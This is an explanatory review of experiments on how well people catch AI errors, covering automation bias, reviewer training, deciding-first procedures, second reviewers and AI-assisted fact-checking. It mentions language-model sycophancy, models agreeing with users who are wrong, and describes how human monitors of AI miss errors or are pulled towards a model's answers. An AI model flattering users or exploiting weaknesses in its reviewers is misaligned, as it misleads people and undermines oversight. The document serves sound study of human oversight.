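The rise in the false-alarm rate was statistically significant, but the rise in the catch rate was not. General wariness of ChatGPT seems a reasonable explanation for the pupils' behavior after the lesson. Puppart and Aru doubt it, because wary pupils should also have accepted fewer wrong answers. But the pupils' acceptance of wrong answers did fall, by about 7 percentage points, and a study of 36 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. If reviewers responded to the lesson as these pupils did, and their AI was wrong 10% of the time, they would catch about 7 more errors in every 1,000 answers and reject about 160 more right answers.

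Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, and Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking. But slower pupils also rejected more of the right answers, so they seem to have been more likely to reject any advice, perhaps because they were trying to solve the puzzles themselves.

A lesson about ChatGPT could make these pupils doubt its answer without teaching them to solve the puzzle. Pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then chose from four other options, one of which was correct. They picked the correct one 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%.

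Other short lessons did better in two experiments that Puppart and Aru cite. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text explaining that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. That text gave readers something more specific to act on than a general account of AI's flaws.

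### Practice in prompting

In a French middle school, pupils who had practised writing and revising prompts dealt better with poor answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop covered how language models work and fail. Pupils then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

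Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important details, so the chatbot tended to give a generic or incomplete answer. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot was correct also differed more between answers to complete prompts and answers to incomplete ones.

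That last result suggests better sensitivity, at least to this kind of fault. However, a pupil could notice a missing detail by comparing the prompt with the exercise sheet, which would not help them spot a false claim in a fluent answer. Clerc and colleagues say their workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

The workshop had a small effect on the pupils' own work. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the other group. Some of this difference could come from who was in each group. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and the researchers had no measure of how good the pupils already were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

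Prompting can also affect whether the AI repeats a person's own mistakes. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for a survival exercise, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants did this before and after training in prompting. For some of them, the training focused on sycophancy.

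After the training, the AI copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors still spread through the conversations. Everyone received one of the two forms of training, so some of the improvement may have come from having done a similar task before. The experiment suggests that when reviewers tell a chatbot what they think and it agrees, its agreement is little evidence that they are right.

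### Teaching people a model's weak spots

In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people check for errors and rely on the AI appropriately in all three areas tested. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that teaching people about AI helps.

Later work with language models was less successful. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) built a system that groups a model's mistakes, describes what each group has in common and teaches people the descriptions. After the teaching, people classified images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model, but they did no better at answering academic multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

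Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's mistakes followed no pattern that anyone could learn. To test this, they sorted questions by topic and calculated two figures for each topic:

coverage = the model's wrong answers on the topic / all its wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers on the topic / right answers on the topic.

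A topic is worth teaching if its coverage and error ratio are both high. A topic with low coverage accounts for too few mistakes to matter, and teaching people about one with a low error ratio would make them distrust many right answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model gets at least one in three questions on the topic wrong.

In a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five topics above this threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

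Stringham and colleagues point out that one weak spot would be easier to learn than five. But people who learned only one would be forewarned of far fewer mistakes. If GPT-4o made 100 errors, a reviewer who had learned its one weak spot perfectly would know to check at most about 34 answers, 11 of them wrong. This would be an efficient use of time, but the other 89 errors would be scattered among problems the model usually gets right. (The researchers left out one type of problem with an accuracy of 0%, which would have been the easiest weakness to teach.) Such teaching may lose much of its value as models improve, unless their remaining mistakes cluster in a few areas.

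Another possibility was that the descriptions were inaccurate. Stringham and colleagues had an AI judge rate how closely automatically written descriptions matched the known weak spots, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Showing GPT-4o a model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, with averages of up to 4.47.

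The third possibility was that people had learned the AI's weak spots but the test could not show it. Mozannar and colleagues measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, but a person may realise that the AI is likely to get a question wrong without knowing the right answer. The Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers often didn't know the right ones.

Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They judged 20 questions, learned Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions, and then judged the same 20 again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it.

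The same descriptions helped here, so inaccuracies in them are a less convincing explanation for the earlier failure. People's inability to answer the questions on their own seems to have mattered more. But the test had no untaught group, so some people might have improved just by considering the questions a second time.

The teaching also made people worse at predicting the AI's failures on some topics. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people applied descriptions of the AI's weak spots to questions the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A short list of weak spots might therefore need examples of what each one does and doesn't cover.

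Predicting a failure before seeing the answer helps people decide whether to use AI, or which answers to pass to an expert. But a reviewer with a finished answer still has to find the mistake, and the Boston University students who had been warned about ChatGPT's weakness in complex mathematics rarely checked its calculations.

### Practice with feedback

People catch more errors while someone is telling them whether they were right, as Shaw and Nave found when they combined feedback with pay. Feedback would count as training only if the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped.

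*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment that did test people without AI after they had used it, though it tested their own judgements and not how well they checked an AI's answers. 300 people with no medical background looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and, after each one, saw the prediction of an AI that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither feedback nor AI.

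All participants saw predictions from the same AI, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy, so that most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdict, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. In this group, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells were blasts fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20. It hardly changed in the other two groups.

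The participants had started out overconfident, with almost half of their answers at 10% or below or at 90% or above. The cautious AI seems to have lowered their confidence to match their ability. If so, the same display could make an underconfident person less well calibrated. The well-calibrated AI was an unhelpful example for beginners, who lacked the accuracy that justified its near-certainty.

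People in the successful group became less sure in general, but did not learn which cells to doubt more. Their accuracy rose by about 4 points, compared with about 3 in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Every group practised and received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of this small gain came from practice or from feedback.

If reviewers became better calibrated in this way, a supervisor could more easily judge how many of their verdicts to recheck, but not which ones. Also, no one in the experiment had to accept or reject an AI's answer. A person who had learned to be less confident in their own judgement might be more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer.

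### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of how people monitor older automated systems and follow their advice. They concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also concluded that people monitor an automated system too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this complacency.

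Yet in an experiment published two years earlier, one kind of training had reduced complacency. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training, and they looked up significantly more information to verify its recommendations than the others did. Checking too little was associated with following false recommendations, although not everyone who checked too little followed them.

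The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training in the experiment reduced complacency but may not have eliminated it, and no training in the newer studies has completely stopped people from accepting wrong answers.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. It holds up best for instructions and short general lessons. The research centre TRR 318 reports that when Peters and Scharlau gave people increasingly unreliable AI advice on classifying images, urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The Estonian pupils' results look similar. But Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of an AI's failures improved error checking, and the French workshop changed how pupils responded to poor answers.

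It is less clear whether these improvements last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the other recent experiments described here in any detail tested people in the same session as the training. A reviewer who checks carefully in the week after a course may stop doing so after seeing hundreds of correct answers.

Exposing people to a system's failures seems the most promising training method to adapt for chatbots. An employer could have reviewers check a set of answers that includes the chatbot's past mistakes, then show them which mistakes they missed. The set would also need plenty of correct answers, because practicing only on mistakes could teach reviewers to reject everything.

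## Do review procedures help, such as deciding before seeing the AI's answer?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, but does not always do so. In an experiment on meals, deciding first and two similar procedures reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. In a trial with heart sounds, physicians who decided first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. When the AI was wrong every time, those who decided first scored 52%, and those who saw its answer first scored 65%. Adding a second reviewer and holding reviewers personally accountable have also had mixed results.

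### Why the order could matter

The argument for deciding first is that it reduces anchoring, people's tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. A reviewer who sees the AI's "high risk" rating first may only look for a reason to change it, while one who has already written "low risk" can compare the two ratings.

Government officials usually see the AI's answer before making their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The low disagreement rate doesn't prove that seeing the rating first sways officials, because they may mostly be confirming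 low-risk ratings, which could be far more accurate.

Agudo and colleagues used mock criminal cases to test whether it matters if people judge before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence in each of three cases. A fictitious AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In both experiments, wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging for themselves. But an AI can't affect a judgement that someone makes before seeing its answer. The value of review as a safeguard depends on the decision people make once they have both their own answer and the AI's.

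### The nutrition experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of that final decision. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" procedures, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Some of them decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

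| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

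The forcing procedures raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but people who used them still found the right ingredient much less often on these questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy didn't measurably change.

Judging by the accuracy figures, people rejected about 28% of right suggestions when they saw them immediately and 33% with a forcing procedure. The procedures made people warier but also somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, with d′, a measure of that ability, rising from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. But if the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and people rejected right and wrong suggestions at the same rates, the procedures would lower overall accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points.

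Buçinca and colleagues found no measurable differences between the three procedures. The experiment therefore supports making people pause but doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

The forcing procedures reduced user satisfaction only modestly. People found them more complex but weren't measurably less willing to use them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) goes further, describing the most effective procedures as often frustrating or cumbersome. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

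The procedures also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The share of them who got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who enjoy effortful thinking less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing advice before and after people gave their own answers. People who often followed wrong advice were not more accurate with advice than both the AI alone and themselves unaided, while the others were. This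 difference is partly true by definition, because following wrong advice lowers accuracy, but people's tendency to follow it stayed stable during the study. Changing when advice appears may not be enough help for some reviewers.

### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

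The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in stages, from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Even on the first ten, they would have scored 90% if they had accepted every AI answer.

In the last block, the AI's verdict was always wrong, so accuracy there is the share of its errors that people caught. People who saw the verdict first caught 65% of the errors, compared with 52% for people who decided first.

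This is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. Accuracy changed differently in the two groups over the four blocks (p = 0.04), but average accuracy over all 40 sounds did not measurably differ. A simple comparison of the last block alone, using the reported averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better for people who decided first, so a large benefit in that block seems unlikely.

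Physicians who decided first often had the right answer and then changed it. From block to block, their final answers got worse and their confidence in their first answers fell, although their first answers did not get measurably worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

They had a reason to give way, because the researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier testing. Suppose a physician believes this figure, is right about 75% of heart sounds, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. In 100 cases, the physician would expect only the AI to be right in 24 (0.96 × 0.25 × 100) and only themselves to be right in 3 (0.04 × 0.75 × 100). Giving way would be correct in 24 of those 27 disagreements. If the AI's true accuracy had dropped to 50%, the physician would be right in three quarters of disagreements, and giving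 way would usually be a mistake.

Few participants realised that the figure no longer applied. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the fall in accuracy, although first answers stayed steady, which counts against this. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the results for that block combine the effects of the AI's mistakes and the mismatched pictures.

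A real malfunction would probably be less extreme than a drop from 90% to 0% in 40 cases. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. In a clinic, they would have more evidence to defend a first answer, but also less time.

### Arguments for both answers, and time to research

Another way to keep people from relying too heavily on the AI's answer is to show them arguments for the alternative. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions alone, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly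 when the researchers tested it beforehand.

People's first answers were right 55% of the time. Their final answers were right 73% of the time with the two arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. However, people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers, probably because they were less sure of a model that was usually right.

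Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had first been wrong, or 37.5%. That figure overstates how often they caught an error, because in 20 of these cases the model supported the right answer during the discussion. Recchia and colleagues found only 40 cases in which people's questioning had elicited contradictions or useful information from the model. Such questioning would work less well on a model that makes consistent mistakes.

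The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. For each of 48 questions on the same subjects, 106 freelancers estimated which answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research, but it did not help. They scored 73%, and the freelancers without the list scored 74%.

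On average, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The research still had some value, since confidence rose more when the AI was right.

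Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but misleading sources could also have raised people's confidence in wrong answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some people research the questions before reading the AI's answer. Ten other people, not randomly assigned, researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%, the same as people with the AI and the list. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Those answers may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong at it.

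Everyone in both main studies started by making their own judgement. These judgements were often little better than guesses, so people had little reason to stick to them.

### Reading the source or writing an answer first

Reviewers often have to correct a text rather than choose between two answers. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its staff policies. Each question came with the relevant policy document and an AI's reply. Four of the eight replies contained information the document did not support.

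The researchers gave each person one of three procedures for half of the questions. One group read the document before seeing the rest of the task. Another wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's. The third saw highlights on the parts of the document that most resembled the AI's reply.

None of the procedures measurably reduced the damage from faulty replies. People's final answers scored 4.3 on average when the AI's reply was faulty and 5.8 when it was accurate. Some of this gap may come from the questions, because the faulty replies all answered one set of four questions and the accurate replies answered another.

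The procedures may have had little room to help, because people used any part of a faulty reply only 13% of the time, but used accurate replies 92% of the time. They probably did unusually well because the answer was in a document of about 550 words on the same screen, and they had been told to check the AI's reply against it. With about 11 people per procedure, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. Liu and colleagues found that careful chatbot users often read the task page first, but it is unclear whether making careless users do so would help.

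Some people who had a correct answer combined it with the AI's wrong one. In one case, the AI's reply said that employees could book hotels for personal trips with the company credit card, and a participant kept that sentence but added the correct instruction to use a personal card. A written reply can include two conflicting answers, whereas a verdict task requires people to choose one. People who write a draft first may therefore need to be told explicitly to remove anything that contradicts the source.

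Participants who had to write first also complained about the effort of writing a reply from scratch when they could have edited the AI's. On questions where they did not have to write first, they used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that they did this to make up for the extra effort on the other questions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

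### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If each also wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, together they will wrongly reject 19%. The second reviewer adds much less if both tend to miss the same errors. At Sullivan & Cromwell, a second round of review also missed the invented citations.

In a flight-simulator experiment from the 1990s, pairs did no better than people working alone at catching an automated aid's errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. On average, they followed 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six events that needed a response but that the aid failed to announce.

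However, the second person was not an independent reviewer. Both people watched the same screen, only the pilot could respond to events, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on. People may also feel less responsible for a task they share. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, points out that this also happens when people share a task with a machine.

In Skitka's experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction also made no measurable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who heard an explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it did better, rejecting 57% of the wrong instructions, compared with 36% after the usual training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

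A second person can also give an opinion without doing the task jointly. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI. When another person's opinion always appeared next to the AI's, people followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. Their accuracy did not measurably change, and they took longer. The effects were similar when the researchers said the second opinion came from another AI.

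This is to be expected when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 two-choice questions, and a person whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's is right on 80%. The person will correctly contradict the AI 80 times and wrongly contradict it 180 times, so someone who becomes suspicious at every disagreement will be misled more often than helped.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants ask for second opinions. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

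### Personal accountability

An employer can also hold reviewers accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with airline pilots in simulated flights in *Automation bias*, and found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

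In the experiment reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students the researchers had made accountable.

These studies don't settle the question for AI-written text. Accountability probably helps most when a reviewer could find the error with more effort. It can't help a reviewer who has checked carefully and still believes the AI. It also didn't stop the lawyers who filed invented citations, even though they were already accountable to a judge.

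### Making use of disagreement

Reviewers judge most independently when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or when a second reviewer sees neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's. Reading the source first protects less against the AI's influence, because a reviewer can read it without forming a view. Even an independent judgement is useful only if it is accurate enough to reveal the AI's mistakes and someone acts on it.

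In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, a disagreement gives the reviewer a reason for skepticism, but someone still has to verify the answer. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could only replay the same recording. An organisation could instead keep the reviewer's first answer on record and send each disagreement to a third person with access to other evidence. In the film-review example, the third person would have to settle 260 of 1,000 cases and, if always right, would correct 80 of the AI's 100 errors.

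The real figure would probably be lower, because in the decisions that Berger and colleagues pooled, people working alone disagreed with only about 57% of the AI's errors. The remaining errors would never reach the third person.

Deciding first also takes a lot of time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task before using the AI's answer. That may be acceptable for a quick verdict on a scan, but it would remove most of the reason for having an AI draft a long report.

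The answers physicians give before seeing the AI's can also reveal that the AI has started to fail. A physician who is right 75% of the time would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27 of 100 heart sounds. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree on about 50, and if it were always wrong, on 75. A hospital that counted these disagreements across all its physicians could detect the change even if no single physician noticed it. It would need to count first answers, because physicians who switch to the AI's answer would hide many of the disagreements.

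## Does a second AI help people check the first?

A second AI can help people check more accurately, but it can also lead them to repeat its mistakes. Law students who reviewed court filings with an AI assistant judged about 94% of the legal requirements correctly, compared with 88% without it, and took about a quarter less time. In a larger study of harder questions, two kinds of AI help barely changed people's overall accuracy. But on questions the AI got wrong by itself, people were right about 36% of the time without help and about 21% with it.

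### Opportunity and risk

People and models may make different mistakes, in which case each could correct some of the other's. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were questions of fact, and others asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether an AI system had behaved deceptively. At least three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. AI models judged the same items.

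Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the risk as the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. The table shows both for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 78.0%. In practice, the result depends on which items people decide:

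combined accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity items that people decide − risk items that people decide.

If people decide every item, the combination gains 12.7 points and loses 15.5, so it scores 2.8 points below Sonnet. It beats Sonnet only if people decide more of the opportunity items than of the risk items.

People and Sonnet often failed on the same items. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been about 22% (62.5% × 34.7%). Still, Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash than either model's did with people's, so a person was a more useful partner for each model than the other model. The opportunity is probably smaller in everyday review, because the researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70% and dropped many on which models were nearly perfect.

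### Help that pulls people towards the model

Other participants judged the same items with one of two kinds of help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. For others, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest blank.

| Kind of help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the model got wrong | Change on items the model got right |
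|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out in the overall figures, but they matter when combining people with a model. At these rates, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini.

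Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the groups' answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the fall. They also sorted the items by the answers the models gave on their own, which were not always the answers participants saw. On two tasks, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. Candidate answers from Sonnet without search lowered people's accuracy on one of these tasks, a set of hard factual questions, by 26 points.

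The drop from about 36% to about 21% mostly measures lost independence. It is not a drop in the catch rate, because people without help never saw the model's answer. When they were right and the model was wrong, they had reached a better answer on their own. To find out whether help makes people miss errors they are shown, researchers would need to show both groups the same wrong answer and help only one group.

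Two other results come closer to that test. They cover cases on two of the tasks where the candidate answer Sonnet preferred was wrong and another was right. Among people who picked one of the candidates, only 11% on one task and 16% on the other picked the right one, even though they could not see which one Sonnet preferred. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the questions may have misled both people and the model.

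In the household-robot task, people caught 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. They also approved more of the safe plans when they had help, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans, safe or not.

An AI's help can mislead people even when the AI's own answer is right. The answer to one question was a Danish film director, identified only by how many years separated his birth from those of two other people. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the help did not show that answer. It gave each of three people a different starting fact, and they arrived at three different wrong directors. One of the three people working alone found the right one. The researchers picked this case from those where help made the most difference, so it doesn't show how often help misleads people.

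### Evidence without the verdict

People seem to rely on an assistant more sensibly when they see the evidence it found but not its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to fact-check replies that Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. Specially trained raters had already decided which sentences were accurate.

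The researchers then recruited ten groups of about 70 people. One group checked sentences alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
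| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) The reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong, despite repeated warnings that they might be wrong. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also made people less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, which fits Kim and colleagues' results on links to sources. People who saw a case for each verdict did about as well as people with no help.

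This is better evidence about reliance than about overall accuracy. Accuracy was statistically significantly higher with quotations than with no help (p = 0.023), but Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, and quotations alone did not do significantly better overall than quotations with reasoning and a verdict. They also report accuracy for true and false sentences combined, so it isn't clear how many more of Gemini's false sentences people caught.

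In a later round with the same pool of people, who by then had practice, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Without help, people were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practised checkers may already have known how to find the evidence, in which case the AI would mainly have added its conclusions.

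Every version of the help also made people slower than working alone. Help with planning a search may be less useful than help with finding evidence, since GPT-4's list of points to research did not help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

### Giving people only the doubtful answers

An organisation could let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. This is like flagging the answers the AI is unsure about, except that nobody looks at the unflagged ones.

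Jain and colleagues got more accurate verdicts by combining an AI fact-checker with people. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the people's accuracy. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the majority view of several people working without help was right more often than the fact-checker. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and cut wrong verdicts from about 236 to 205. In a later experiment that gave people quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%, with about 167 wrong verdicts.

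Practice may explain much of the last step, because the researchers opened that experiment to people who had done the task before. In the final round, accuracy was 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

A follow-up on more varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gain. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from science to long stories. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The opportunity was only 8.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to tell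 a gain of that size from chance.

GPT-5-mini's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to show where people would do better. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with other models. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human answer, the average result was 0.3 points below whichever of the person or the model was better alone, even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards.

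Confident mistakes are the hardest to catch this way. On 39 unsafe household-robot tasks, people gave the right answer but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked it, so a rule that compared their consistency kept Sonnet's answer. Jain and colleagues' method succeeded because their fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy on a single kind of task. An organisation would have to confirm the same of its own system before hiding the confident answers from people.

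Xu and colleagues also tested whether showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, helped on questions where the model was least confident. On 122 such questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People therefore gained mainly by adopting right answers. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

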